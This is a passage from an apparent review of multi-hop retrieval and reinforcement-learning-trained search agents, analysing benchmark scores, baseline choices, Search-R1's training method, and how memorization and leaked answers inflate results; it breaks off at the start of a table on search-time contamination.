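| HippoRAG 2 | GPT-4o-mini | 56.7 | 50.0 | 27.0 |
| LogicRAG | GPT-4o-mini | 54.8 | 64.7 | 30.4 |
| Youtu-GraphRAG | GPT-4o-mini | 54.5 | 53.7 | 29.9 |
| ConRAG | GPT-4o-mini | 61.3 | 74.2 | 38.9 |
| LogicRAG | Gemma-4-31B | 60.7 | 60.7 | 32.1 |
| Youtu-GraphRAG | Gemma-4-31B | 67.4 | 69.5 | 43.8 |
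| ConRAG | Gemma-4-31B | 68.4 | 82.9 | 49.4 |

With GPT-4o-mini, HippoRAG 2 beats LogicRAG by two points on HotpotQA but loses to it by 15 on 2WikiMultihopQA. The order also changes with the model. LogicRAG beats Youtu-GraphRAG on all three benchmarks with GPT-4o-mini but loses to it on all three with Gemma. ConRAG comes first in every case, but with Gemma its lead over the next method is 13 points on 2WikiMultihopQA and one on HotpotQA.

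*ConRAG* takes most of its GPT-4o-mini baselines from the LogicRAG paper. The mismatch in HotpotQA pool sizes hardly affected LogicRAG's score, but the single-search baseline is a bigger problem. In *From RAG to Memory*, a single search with NV-Embed-v2 and the same GPT-4o-mini had exact-match scores of 57.3% on HotpotQA, 54.4% on 2WikiMultihopQA and 32.8% on MuSiQue. These are 11 to 14 points above the single-search scores in *ConRAG*'s table, although exact match is normally the stricter measure. The HotpotQA and MuSiQue scores are also higher than LogicRAG's. The prompts and the number of passages may differ, but a weaker dense retriever probably explains much of the gap. Part of any reported gain over "standard RAG" may therefore be due to a weak retriever in the baseline.

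IRCoT's scores depend on its search tool in the same way. In the 2024 tests, its recall@5 on 2WikiMultihopQA was 63.8 with the dense retriever Contriever, 74.4 with ColBERTv2 and 75.6 with BM25, which the original paper used. *IndexRAG* (2026) reran IRCoT with the same dense retriever as its other methods, which makes the comparison fairer, but its IRCoT therefore differs from the 2022 version. The original paper reported a gain of 13.2 F1 points over a single search on 2WikiMultihopQA, whereas IRCoT gained 1.8 in the 2024 tests with ColBERTv2.

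When the questions, pool and retriever all stay the same, reruns agree closely. *The Commercial Tax* (2026) used the MuSiQue file released with HippoRAG 2 and measured a recall@5 of 69.55 for NV-Embed-v2, compared with the published 69.7.

Larger tables of borrowed baselines deserve more suspicion. *THOR* (Ling, Xu and Sun, 2026) lists more than 20 earlier methods. In its table, IRCoT beats Iter-RetGen, another method that alternates searching and writing, by 8.7 points of F1 on 2WikiMultihopQA but loses to it by 16.8 on MuSiQue. It also gives another method, BELLE, an EM of 50.5 and an F1 of 42.1 on MuSiQue. Every exact match has an F1 of 1, so average EM can't exceed average F1 on the same answers, and at least one of the two numbers must be wrong.

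### Better retrieval without better answers

Recall can rise with almost no change in answer quality. On HotpotQA, HippoRAG 2's recall of supporting paragraphs was 1.8 points higher than NV-Embed-v2's, but its F1 was only 0.2 higher and its EM was 0.1 lower. With recall already near 95, most of the remaining errors come from reading and scoring. On MuSiQue, five more points of recall raised F1 by about three points, and on 2WikiMultihopQA, 14 more points of recall raised it by nearly ten.

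Average recall also doesn't show how often a retriever finds all the evidence a question needs. If one retriever finds both supporting paragraphs for half the questions and neither for the rest, and another finds exactly one for every question, both have a recall of 50%, but only the first ever gives the model a complete chain. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues therefore also measured the share of questions for which the top five results included every supporting paragraph. HippoRAG raised that share from 37.1% to 75.7% on 2WikiMultihopQA and from 16.1% to 22.4% on MuSiQue, but lowered it slightly on HotpotQA, from 59.0% to 57.9%.

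This stricter count also separates newer methods more clearly. In *Read the Route*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) use a language model's internal attention signals, without generating any text, to identify which entity a description refers to, then use the result to guide a PageRank walk. Averaged over the three benchmarks, their method beat the best of nine others by 3.5 points on recall@5 and by 7.4 points on the share of questions with complete evidence. Its recall lead reached 6.3 points on MuSiQue's four-hop questions.

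A model can still answer wrongly when it has all the evidence. Liu and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B, a small model, both supporting paragraphs and four distractors for 304 two-hop MuSiQue questions. It answered 62.5% correctly when the question named the bridge entity and 40.1% when the question described it. MuSiQue's descriptions therefore make the reading harder as well as the search.

A system that retrieves more of the supporting paragraphs sometimes answers less accurately. On MuSiQue, *WFM* (2026), a system that searches a linked wiki in several rounds, had 0.66 points lower recall of supporting paragraphs in its top 20 than Youtu-GraphRAG, but its answers were 4.1 points more accurate. A model's existing knowledge can also hide a retrieval gain. On IIRC, another multi-step benchmark, IRCoT raised GPT-3's retrieval recall by 21 points without improving its answers. GPT-3 did about as well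 there with no documents, so Khot and colleagues suspect that it had learned the relevant facts in training.

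## Do gains from reinforcement learning hold across benchmarks?

HippoRAG, IRCoT and similar methods change how a language model searches without changing the model itself. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains the model by rewarding it when its searches lead to a right answer. Agents trained this way usually score higher than models that search only once on the four Wikipedia benchmarks. The size of the gain and the best training method vary with the benchmark and the size of the model.

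### How Search-R1 trains an agent

Many later papers use Search-R1, by Jin and colleagues, as their point of comparison. Training its agent to search while it reasons takes 500 repetitions of four steps:

1. Take a batch of questions from the combined training sets of HotpotQA and Natural Questions, a set of mostly single-hop questions that people typed into Google.
2. Let the current model answer each one, with at most four actions and three passages per search.
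3. Give a reward of 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference, and 0 otherwise.
4. Adjust the model so that its choices in better-than-expected attempts become more likely, and its choices in worse ones less likely.

One question is about the city and state where the singer behind the women's fragrance Curious was born. A trained agent searched for the fragrance, found that it was Britney Spears's, searched for her birthplace and answered "McComb, Mississippi", which earns a reward of 1. A model trained without search guessed Beyoncé and answered "Houston", which earns 0. The model gets no feedback on individual searches, so it has to learn which ones were useful from the reward for the whole attempt.

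The last step needs an estimate of what to expect. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second model to predict the reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has the model try the same question several times, five in Search-R1, and compares the attempts with each other. If attempt $i$ earns reward $r_i$, and the group's rewards have mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the attempt's advantage is

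$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}.$$

With two right answers in five attempts, $\bar r = 0.4$ and $\sigma = 0.49$, so the right attempts get an advantage of 1.22 and the wrong ones $-0.82$. If all five fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

Each attempt contains text that the model wrote and text that the search engine returned. Without a correction, training would also push the model to predict the retrieved passages word by word. Jin and colleagues therefore mask them. Let $I(y_t)$ be 1 if the model wrote token $y_t$ and 0 if the token came from a search result, and let $\pi_\theta$ be the probability that the model gives to a token after the question $x$ and all the text so far. Leaving out the terms that limit the size of each update, the model changes in the direction

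$$\frac{1}{\sum_t I(y_t)}\sum_t I(y_t)\,A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Without the mask, the 7B model's exact-match (EM) score fell from 43.3 to 32.5 on HotpotQA and from 19.6 to 10.8 on MuSiQue. But for a 3B model, the mask slightly lowered scores on MuSiQue (from 5.3 to 4.9) and Bamboogle (from 10.4 to 8.8, a difference of two questions).

### What the 41% averages

Jin and colleagues report that Search-R1 improves on RAG by 41% with Qwen2.5-7B and by 20% with Qwen2.5-3B. The RAG baseline searches once with the original question, over the same 2018 Wikipedia and with the same retriever. These are the 7B results behind the 41%, in EM:

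| Dataset | Used in training | RAG | Search-R1 | Gain in points | Relative gain | Reduction in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Yes | 34.9 | 48.0 | 13.1 | 38% | 20% |
| TriviaQA | No | 58.5 | 63.8 | 5.3 | 9% | 13% |
| PopQA | No | 39.2 | 45.7 | 6.5 | 17% | 11% |
| HotpotQA | Yes | 29.9 | 43.3 | 13.4 | 45% | 19% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | No | 23.5 | 38.2 | 14.7 | 63% | 19% |
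| MuSiQue | No | 5.8 | 19.6 | 13.8 | 238% | 15% |
| Bamboogle | No | 20.8 | 43.2 | 22.4 | 108% | 28% |
| Average score | | 30.4 | 43.1 | 12.7 | 42% | 18% |

The gains on MuSiQue and HotpotQA are almost equal in percentage points, but the relative gain on MuSiQue is five times as large. RAG answered only 5.8% of MuSiQue questions correctly, so each extra point there is a 17% improvement. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, each extra point is an improvement of less than 2%. MuSiQue shows the smallest reduction in wrong answers of the four multi-hop benchmarks.

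The headline gain compares the two average scores over all seven datasets. The same comparison gives a gain of 80% on the four multi-hop benchmarks and 19% on the three that are not multi-hop. Averaging the seven relative gains instead gives 74%.

The headline gains also come from the better of two trained agents at each model size. Jin and colleagues trained both the base version of each model, which has only learned to continue text, and the instruct version, which has also learned to follow instructions. The base version did better at 7B and the instruct version at 3B. With the other version, the gains would have been 27% at 7B and 12% at 3B. At 14B, the gain over RAG was 70%, partly because RAG did worse there than at 7B.

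Later comparisons with Search-R1 vary in the same way. *SearchGym* (2026), which trains agents in a simulated search environment, reports relative gains over Search-R1 of 10.4% with Qwen2.5-7B and about 80% with Llama-3.2-3B.

### Where the order reverses

The full results also include a closed-book baseline and two other methods. Search-o1 prompts an untrained model to search whenever its reasoning lacks a fact. The other method uses RL to train a model that can reason but not search:

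| Model | Method | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Closed-book | 18.3 | 25.0 | 3.1 | 12.0 |
| 7B | RAG | 29.9 | 23.5 | 5.8 | 20.8 |
| 7B | Search-o1 | 18.7 | 17.6 | 5.8 | 29.6 |
| 7B | RL without search | 24.2 | 27.3 | 8.3 | 29.6 |
| 7B | Search-R1, base | 43.3 | 38.2 | 19.6 | 43.2 |
| 3B | Closed-book | 14.9 | 24.4 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 3B | RAG | 25.5 | 22.6 | 4.7 | 8.0 |
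| 3B | Search-o1 | 22.1 | 21.8 | 5.4 | 32.0 |
| 3B | RL without search | 20.1 | 26.8 | 5.5 | 22.4 |
| 3B | Search-R1, base | 28.4 | 27.3 | 4.9 | 8.8 |
| 3B | Search-R1, instruct | 32.4 | 31.9 | 10.3 | 26.4 |

At both sizes, RL without search scores lower than RAG on HotpotQA and higher on the other three. One search helps much more on HotpotQA than on Bamboogle, whose makers chose questions that a direct search fails on. Testing only on HotpotQA would therefore suggest that retrieval helps more than RL, and testing only on Bamboogle would suggest the opposite. At 14B, RL without search beats RAG on HotpotQA too, by 30.6 to 27.9.

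On 2WikiMultihopQA, RAG scores slightly lower than no retrieval at 7B, where both are close to the 23% expected from guessing. At 14B, RAG scores much lower (16.0 against 25.3). The 2018 Wikipedia lacks much of the evidence, so a model that reads three unhelpful passages may decline to answer when it would otherwise have guessed. This would explain a score below the guessing rate.

The 3B agent shows that RL training does not always teach a model to search well. The trained base version is within a point of RAG on MuSiQue and Bamboogle. On Bamboogle, Search-o1 answered 40 of the 125 questions correctly with no further training, compared with 33 for the trained instruct version and 11 for the trained base version. Its 29-question lead over the base version is too large to be chance, though its seven-question lead over the instruct version could be, because the set is so small.

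One likely reason is that a weak model rarely succeeds, so it has nothing to learn from on most questions. When Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO in *REX-RAG*, the model failed every attempt at more than 85% of questions early in training.

The choice between PPO and GRPO also depends on the benchmark. Jin and colleagues trained both 7B versions with each:

| 7B version | Training algorithm | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue | Bamboogle |
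|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | PPO | 43.3 | 38.2 | 19.6 | 43.2 |
| Base | GRPO | 32.6 | 29.7 | 12.5 | 36.0 |
| Instruct | PPO | 37.0 | 41.4 | 14.6 | 36.8 |
| Instruct | GRPO | 38.6 | 34.6 | 16.2 | 40.0 |

With the instruct version, GRPO scores higher than PPO on three benchmarks but 6.8 points lower on 2WikiMultihopQA. *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* retrained Search-R1 with both algorithms and tested it on 400 hard questions. PPO again scored higher on 2WikiMultihopQA, by 36.0 to 32.5 with Qwen3-8B and by 24.0 to 22.5 with Qwen3-1.7B. Neither paper explains why PPO does better on this benchmark.

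GRPO's results also depend heavily on its settings. When Jin and colleagues reduced the number of attempts per question from five to one, the base version's score rose from 29.7 to 41.3 on 2WikiMultihopQA and from 35.0 to 41.0 on average across seven datasets.

The choice of Search-R1 baseline can therefore add several points to a new method's reported gain. REX-RAG adds hints to failed attempts so that the model tries other lines of reasoning. The paper reports an average of 43.2 at 7B, 3.6 points above the 39.6 of Search-R1's instruct version trained with GRPO. The comparison is reasonable because REX-RAG also uses GRPO, but Search-R1's best 7B agent, the base version trained with PPO, averaged 43.1. Against that agent, REX-RAG leads by 5.5 points on 2WikiMultihopQA and by 1.6 on Bamboogle, a difference of two questions. It ties on MuSiQue and trails on HotpotQA and all three single-hop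 sets.

### Does the training set predict where an agent wins?

If agents mainly learned the style of their training questions, each would do best on its own training set. *ReSearch* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained the same Qwen2.5 models as Search-R1, but on MuSiQue alone. It used the same 2018 Wikipedia and an E5 retriever, so its agents are fairly close to Search-R1's. It differed, however, in using GRPO instead of PPO, five passages per search instead of three, and a reward based on answer F1 instead of exact match.

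The table adds REX-RAG and an agent that Zhao and colleagues, who repaired the 2018 Wikipedia, trained with Search-R1's method. For this agent they used the unrepaired corpus in both training and testing:

| Agent | Starting model | Training questions | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B, base | Natural Questions, HotpotQA | 43.3 | 38.2 | 19.6 | 43.2 |
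| REX-RAG | Qwen2.5-7B | Natural Questions, HotpotQA | 42.2 | 43.7 | 19.7 | 44.8 |
| ReSearch | Qwen2.5-7B, instruct | MuSiQue | 43.5 | 47.6 | 22.3 | 42.4 |
| Search-R1's method, by Zhao and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA, MuSiQue | 44.6 | 43.8 | 15.8 | 46.6 |

ReSearch, which trained on MuSiQue, has the best score on it, but by only 2.6 points. Its biggest lead over Search-R1, 9.4 points, is on 2WikiMultihopQA, which neither agent trained on. The two are level on HotpotQA, which Search-R1 trained on. The agent that Zhao and colleagues trained partly on MuSiQue has the lowest MuSiQue score of the four, even though it uses a newer model. The training set predicts these scores poorly, and details such as the reward and the number of passages may matter more.

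A larger model doesn't always score higher. ReSearch's 32B instruct agent beat its 7B counterpart on MuSiQue (26.4 against 22.3) and Bamboogle (56.8 against 42.4) but scored lower on 2WikiMultihopQA (44.9 against 47.6).

More varied training data did not clearly raise scores. Zhao and colleagues kept the amount of training constant and varied the number of different questions. Search-R1's method averaged 46.3 with 9,000 questions seen five times each, and 43.3 with 45,000 seen once. But more variety made training more stable for some methods.

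Weak baselines can also distort these comparisons. The Search-R1 and ReSearch papers both ran IRCoT on the untrained 7B instruct model, but it scored 13.3 on HotpotQA in the Search-R1 paper and 30.3 in the ReSearch paper. Their single-search baselines were only two points apart. The trained agent's lead over IRCoT is therefore 30 points in the Search-R1 paper and 13 in the ReSearch paper.

### Four training methods under one setup

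To remove differences between setups, some researchers copy an existing one and change a single part. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) does this with Search-R1's pipeline, dataset and retriever. Zhao and colleagues went further and retrained four methods in one codebase, on the same 9,000 questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue.

The methods differ in how they assign credit. Search-R1 gives each whole attempt one score. GiGPO compares steps that different attempts took from similar points. IGPO rewards each search for raising the probability the model assigns to the right answer. Tree-GRPO branches an attempt partway through and compares the branches.

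They repeated the experiment with three starting models and two ways of writing a search request: a standard tool-call format called Hermes, and Search-R1's simple tags. The table shows the winner and its EM score in each case, on the repaired corpus. The average also includes PopQA:

| Starting model and format | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue | Bamboogle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
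| Qwen3-8B, Hermes | Search-R1, 57.9 | Search-R1, 70.6 | Search-R1, 27.0 | GiGPO, 52.0 | Search-R1, 49.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Hermes | Search-R1, 52.8 | GiGPO, 67.6 | Search-R1, 21.6 | Search-R1, 45.8 | Search-R1, 45.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, tags | Tree-GRPO, 52.1 | Tree-GRPO, 63.7 | GiGPO, 25.0 | GiGPO, 52.5 | GiGPO, 45.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, tags | Tree-GRPO, 48.6 | Tree-GRPO, 59.8 | GiGPO, 21.5 | Search-R1, 40.8 | Tree-GRPO, 41.3 |
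| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, tags | Search-R1, 52.6 | Search-R1, 63.4 | Search-R1, 25.2 | GiGPO, 44.0 | Search-R1, 45.5 |

No method scores highest on all four benchmarks in any row, although the training questions, corpus and code are the same throughout. Some leads are too small to mean much, such as Tree-GRPO's 0.02-point lead over IGPO on HotpotQA in the third row.

Other gaps are large. IGPO averaged 49.1 with Qwen3-8B in the Hermes format, close to the best method, but only 29.7 with Qwen2.5-7B-Base. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the base model's estimate of the right answer's probability was too unreliable to serve as a reward. IGPO would have looked like a leading method if it had been tested only on Qwen3-8B.

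Changing the format also often affected scores more than changing the method. With Qwen3-8B, Search-R1's method scored 70.6 on 2WikiMultihopQA in the Hermes format and 59.9 with tags.

The corpus also affects how the methods rank. In the Qwen3-8B Hermes setting, Search-R1's method came first when training and testing both used the repaired Wikipedia, and the four averages spanned 4.9 points. When both used the unrepaired 2018 copy, it came third, and the averages spanned 1.1 points. Some published differences of a point or two between methods tested on that copy may therefore reverse on a better corpus.

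Search-R1's method, the simplest of the four, had the best average in three of the five rows. So more elaborate reward schemes do not reliably improve on it, at least on these benchmarks.

### From short Wikipedia questions to GAIA

Most of these agents train on questions with answers of a few words, mostly from Wikipedia. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, tested how such agents do on GAIA. They ran six earlier 7B agents and two of their own on the same 1,176 questions, including 103 GAIA questions that need no attached files. They first removed questions that a strong model judged faulty, which left 83 of Bamboogle's 125. A language-model judge marked the answers, so the scores are higher than the EM scores above:

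| Agent | Searched during training | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue | Bamboogle | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroSearch | A model imitating a search engine | 13.8 | 17.6 | 11.4 | 53.9 | 8.4 |
| R1-Searcher | Fixed Wikipedia | 62.6 | 61.6 | 51.5 | 62.4 | 4.9 |
| Search-R1 | Fixed Wikipedia | 72.8 | 78.4 | 61.0 | 75.3 | 18.7 |
| ASearcher | Live web | 84.8 | 84.4 | 64.9 | 74.4 | 16.9 |
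| DeepResearcher | Live web | 79.8 | 85.4 | 62.8 | 78.3 | 20.6 |
| WebSailor | Live web | 92.8 | 88.8 | 69.0 | 86.8 | 34.0 |
| Wan and colleagues, first agent | Live web | 80.3 | 92.0 | 67.0 | 84.3 | 26.2 |
| Wan and colleagues, final agent | Live web | 92.0 | 90.8 | 81.0 | 92.8 | 49.2 |

R1-Searcher, which was trained with a fixed Wikipedia index, answers about 60% of the HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA questions correctly but only five of the 103 GAIA questions. Search-R1 answers 19 of the GAIA questions correctly. Wan and colleagues' first agent was trained on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and 2WikiMultihopQA with live web search, and it scored 92.0 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 26.2 on GAIA. Some skill evidently carries over, but the table has no row for an untrained model, so we can't tell from it how much of a GAIA score comes from the training.

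Agents' rankings carry over between benchmarks better than their scores do. The same three agents lead on MuSiQue and GAIA, in the same order. Rankings on 2WikiMultihopQA carry over less well. The first agent beats WebSailor on that benchmark but loses to it on the other nine datasets in the test, including the other two that the first agent trained on. WebSailor trained on synthetic, deliberately difficult questions.

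Between the first and final agents, the GAIA score nearly doubled while the 2WikiMultihopQA score fell by about a point. Wan and colleagues made four changes:

- A cheap language model judged the answers during training, replacing answer F1, which rewards some wrong answers.
- They replaced GRPO with RLOO, an algorithm that updates the model only on attempts by its current version.
- They added harder questions to the training data, removed faulty ones, and kept those that the agent solved occasionally but not usually. This left 5,512 questions.
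- At test time, the agent could recover from a malformed tool call. Previously, such an error ended the attempt.

The last change added about 1.2 points to the average over all ten datasets. Wan and colleagues don't report a separate GAIA score for each change, so it's unclear whether harder questions, the reward or the algorithm improved transfer most. A team that tested only on 2WikiMultihopQA would have seen no benefit from any of these changes.

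### Does training make an agent better at searching?

The strongest evidence that the gains hold across benchmarks comes from datasets the agent never trained on. Search-R1's 7B agent outscored RAG by an average of 13.3 points on its two training datasets and 12.5 points on five others. Both systems searched the same corpus with the same retriever, so a better search engine can't explain the gains, and memorized training answers can't explain those on the other five datasets.

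However, the RAG baseline searches only once, and training also teaches a model to write answers in the expected form. Comparing the agent with a model trained by RL without search controls for the second problem, since both had the same training questions and reward. Search-R1's 7B base agent beat the model without search by 11 to 19 points on the four multi-hop benchmarks. On Bamboogle, the lead shrank from 13.6 points at 7B to 4.0 points (five questions) at 14B, probably because the larger model could answer more questions without searching.

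ReSearch's gains also hold when a language-model judge accepts differently worded answers. Across four benchmarks, three of which were not used in its training, its 7B instruct agent beat the best untrained baseline by 9 to 20 points in exact match and by 11 to 22 points with the judge.

Gains can also carry over from much more distant training material. In *Harness-1*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) first taught a 20B agent to use its tools from examples by GPT-5.4, then trained it by RL on questions about US company filings. On HotpotQA, it kept 84% of the needed documents in its final selection, compared with 40% for the untrained model. Part of that gain comes from the software around the agent, which keeps track of documents and checks claims. The trained model came across 86% of the needed documents during its search and the untrained model 82%, so most of the improvement was in choosing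 what to keep.

Zhao and colleagues tested the agents' queries directly. At each step of a trained agent's search, they gave the history so far to the untrained model and asked it to write the next query. They then compared what the two queries found, using 2,000 questions that they had not used for training:

| Training method | Needed documents found, trained agent | Needed documents found, untrained model | Repeated documents, trained agent | Repeated documents, untrained model |
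|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 37.2% | 41.7% | 4.2% | 7.9% |
| GiGPO | 49.6% | 40.0% | 10.5% | 7.6% |
| IGPO | 43.1% | 43.6% | 40.2% | 36.0% |
| Tree-GRPO | 39.8% | 42.6% | 26.5% | 8.7% |

Only GiGPO made the agent's queries better at finding evidence. Search-R1's queries found less evidence than the untrained model's, though they also returned fewer documents the agent had already seen. The test doesn't measure the decision to search again, because the untrained model always continues from a point the trained agent chose. Jin and colleagues found that their agent searched more often as training went on, so learning when to keep searching may explain more of its gain than learning to write better queries.

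Jiang, Shi and colleagues also compared a 32B Search-R1 agent with Qwen3-32B, a model without Search-R1's training that may not be the one Search-R1 started from. Search-R1's final selection included more of the needed documents on seven of eight benchmarks, including HotpotQA (45% against 34%). The exception was a version of BrowseComp, where Search-R1 scored 5% and Qwen3-32B scored 7%. But over the whole search, Qwen3-32B found more of the needed documents on all eight benchmarks.

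## How much of a score comes from memory or from leaked answers?

An agent can answer a benchmark question correctly without finding the evidence. The model may know the answer from training, or a search may return a page that lists the benchmark's questions with their answers. Testing the model without tools estimates how much of the score comes from memory. To detect leaked answers, researchers have to read what the agent's searches returned.

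### Questions that models answer without tools

The 7B model in Search-R1's closed-book tests scored only 3.1 on MuSiQue and 12.0 on Bamboogle, but recent large models can answer far more from memory. *LiveBrowseComp*, from May 2026, tested six of them without tools on four benchmarks: GAIA, BrowseComp, a Chinese version of BrowseComp, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level academic questions. Each model solved between 20.4% and 62.0% of the questions in each benchmark within four tries, and the average across the 24 model-benchmark pairs was 38.9%.

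Every model solved at least a fifth of the GAIA questions without opening a web page or a file, whereas GPT-4 without tools answered about 4% correctly in 2023. GAIA's answers were unpublished, but models can learn the facts behind them in training.

Allowing four tries raises these numbers. If a model's tries were independent and every question equally hard, a single-try score of 11.6% would give 38.9% within four tries, since $1-(1-0.116)^4 = 0.389$. If the model gave the same answer every time, its single-try score would also be 38.9%. The actual average single-try score is between these two. The prompt also told the models to make their best guess when unsure.

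Some models rely on memory even when they have tools. In *MCP-Flow*, GPT-4o and Qwen3 often tried to answer GAIA questions from what they already knew. When a small model trained on tool use wrote the first tool call for them, Qwen3-4B went from 11 to 22 correct answers out of 103 and GPT-4o from 30 to 35, while Claude Sonnet 4 went only from 57 to 59. Weaker models therefore seem to lose points on GAIA by not using their tools, although part of the gain came from steering models away from offline tools.

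### Searching when the evidence is missing

The other two tests in *LiveBrowseComp* used only BrowseComp-Plus, a subset of BrowseComp that comes with its own collection of documents, so their results don't cover GAIA. Labels in the collection show which documents support each answer and which only look relevant. The researchers deleted the supporting documents and let the agents search the rest. The table gives the percentage of questions solved within four tries:

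| Model | No tools | Search without the supporting documents |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 8.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5 | 2.3 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3 | 9.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3 | 7.4 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7 | 2.8 |
| Average | 26.1 | 6.2 |

All six models did worse with a search engine that couldn't help them than with no search engine. *LiveBrowseComp* concludes that agents guess an answer from memory and use search mostly to confirm it, so they fail when nothing confirms the guess.

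The 20-point drop could also come from agents abandoning remembered answers that they can't find support for, which many users would want. Differences between the prompts probably account for some of the drop. The closed-book prompt asked for a best guess, while the search prompt that most models received told them to cross-check sources and avoid unsupported speculation.

The third test traced each search query to the place where its key information first appeared. For every model, more than half of the queries started from information the model had come up with itself rather than read in an earlier result. In later rounds the share was above 60%. When a search returned a supporting document, the models used it within the next three rounds only 25% to 32% of the time.

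A query based on the model's own idea can be a good one. If an agent remembers that Sam Nujoma was Namibia's first president and searches for his successor, the test counts that query as coming from the model, but the agent has only skipped a step. The low use of supporting documents is a clearer weakness.

### Questions too recent to remember

The same researchers wrote a new benchmark, also called LiveBrowseComp, to remove the advantage of memory. Each of its 335 questions depends on at least one fact published in the 90 days before they built it, and they avoided events that had made world news. All 11 models they tested scored below 2% without tools.

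With tools, the models averaged 28.0% to 43.2% on the new questions, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. Individual models scored 14 to 36 points lower on the new questions. People using web search did about equally well on both sets, solving 31% of the new questions and 30% of BrowseComp's. This is good evidence that BrowseComp scores depend partly on what models already know, although the researchers used only one search service.

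The ranking changed less than the scores. GPT-5.4, Seed 2.0 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the top three places on both benchmarks, though in a different order. DeepSeek v3.2 moved the most, from last place to sixth. MiniMax M2.5, which had the best closed-book score on BrowseComp, came last on the new questions. The rank correlation between the two benchmarks was 0.74, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese version. An older benchmark therefore still predicts fairly well which models search best, but its scores overstate how well they do on new facts.

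### Hard questions with memory forbidden

*Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization*, from April 2026, tried to limit memory on the Wikipedia benchmarks. It used 400 questions that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct had got wrong, and the prompt forbade the use of any remembered knowledge beyond common sense. The overall scores imply that 100 questions came from MuSiQue and 50 from each of the other six datasets. The agents searched the 2018 Wikipedia. These are exact-match scores, averaged over four tries:

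| Questions from | Qwen3-8B, untrained | Qwen3-8B, Search-R1 with PPO | Qwen3-8B, the paper's new method | GPT-5.1, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 27.5 | 33.5 | 33.5 | 36.0 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 27.0 | 36.0 | 33.0 | 43.5 |
| MuSiQue | 10.0 | 12.3 | 13.0 | 13.8 |
| Bamboogle | 30.0 | 33.5 | 37.0 | 39.0 |
| All seven datasets | 25.5 | 30.2 | 31.4 | 34.4 |

The five RL methods in the paper raised Qwen3-8B's overall score by 3.3 to 5.9 points. They raised the score of the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B, which started at 11.6, by 8.1 to 10.8 points. In Search-R1's own tests, the trained 7B agent beat the untrained Search-o1 by 14 to 25 points on the four multi-hop benchmarks. On the hard questions in the same benchmarks, Search-R1's training with PPO added only 2 to 9 points.

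The questions may not be the main reason for the smaller gains. Search-R1's 7B agent started from Qwen2.5-7B, while this paper chose Qwen3 for its skill at calling tools, so its 8B model probably had less to learn. Differences between training methods are also hard to detect on a set this small. The new method beats Search-R1 trained with GRPO by 1.5 points, or six questions, which the paper describes as a 5.0% improvement.

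Model size mattered less than usual. The untrained 8B model tied with Qwen3-32B, and the best trained version came within three points of GPT-5.1. This could mean that large models owe part of their usual lead to memory. But no model scored above 36.6, and the 2018 Wikipedia lacks much of the evidence for these benchmarks. Selecting questions that a strong model fails also tends to select those with wrong reference answers. Both problems limit how high any model can score, which narrows the gaps between models.

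The ban is only an instruction. A model can still use a remembered fact to write a query or choose between two passages, and an exact-match score can't detect this. The agents that Zhao and colleagues trained with a similar instruction still answered many questions whose evidence was missing. All the scores in the hard-question test reflect both the ban and the harder questions, so the effect of the ban alone is unknown.

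### Is it a fault to use memory?

*LiveBrowseComp* acknowledges that a correct closed-book answer doesn't prove that a model has seen the benchmark. A model that has read most of Wikipedia will know many of the facts behind HotpotQA without having seen a HotpotQA question. Researchers could separate broad knowledge from memorized test items by writing new questions about old facts, since only broad knowledge would help answer them. LiveBrowseComp's questions depend on new facts, so neither kind of memory helps, and its results can't be used to separate the two.

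Knowledge is also part of searching well. A person who knows the early history of spaceflight will find the rocket in the Bamboogle question about Uranus faster than someone who doesn't, and that isn't cheating. For someone who only wants correct answers to questions like those in the benchmark, the total score is the right measure, wherever the answers come from.

A model's total score is a poor measure of how much search adds. On BrowseComp, subtracting the closed-book score from the total shows that tools added 28.5 points for MiniMax M2.5 and 49.4 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. This overcorrects a little, because a model that already knows more has fewer questions left to gain. If tools never made a model lose a question it could answer without them, MiniMax solved 51% of the questions it had missed closed-book and DeepSeek solved 62%. By this measure DeepSeek still gains more from search, but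 its lead is 11 points instead of 21.

Total scores can also mislead people who want an agent for questions about last month's events or their own company's files, where training data won't help.

### Three levels of leakage

A web-searching agent can also come across the test itself, which is called search-time contamination. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, distinguish three levels:

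| Level | What the agent finds | How the researchers detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark metadata | A search result whose address points to the benchmark or to a site that posts exam questions | Matching addresses against a list of patterns |
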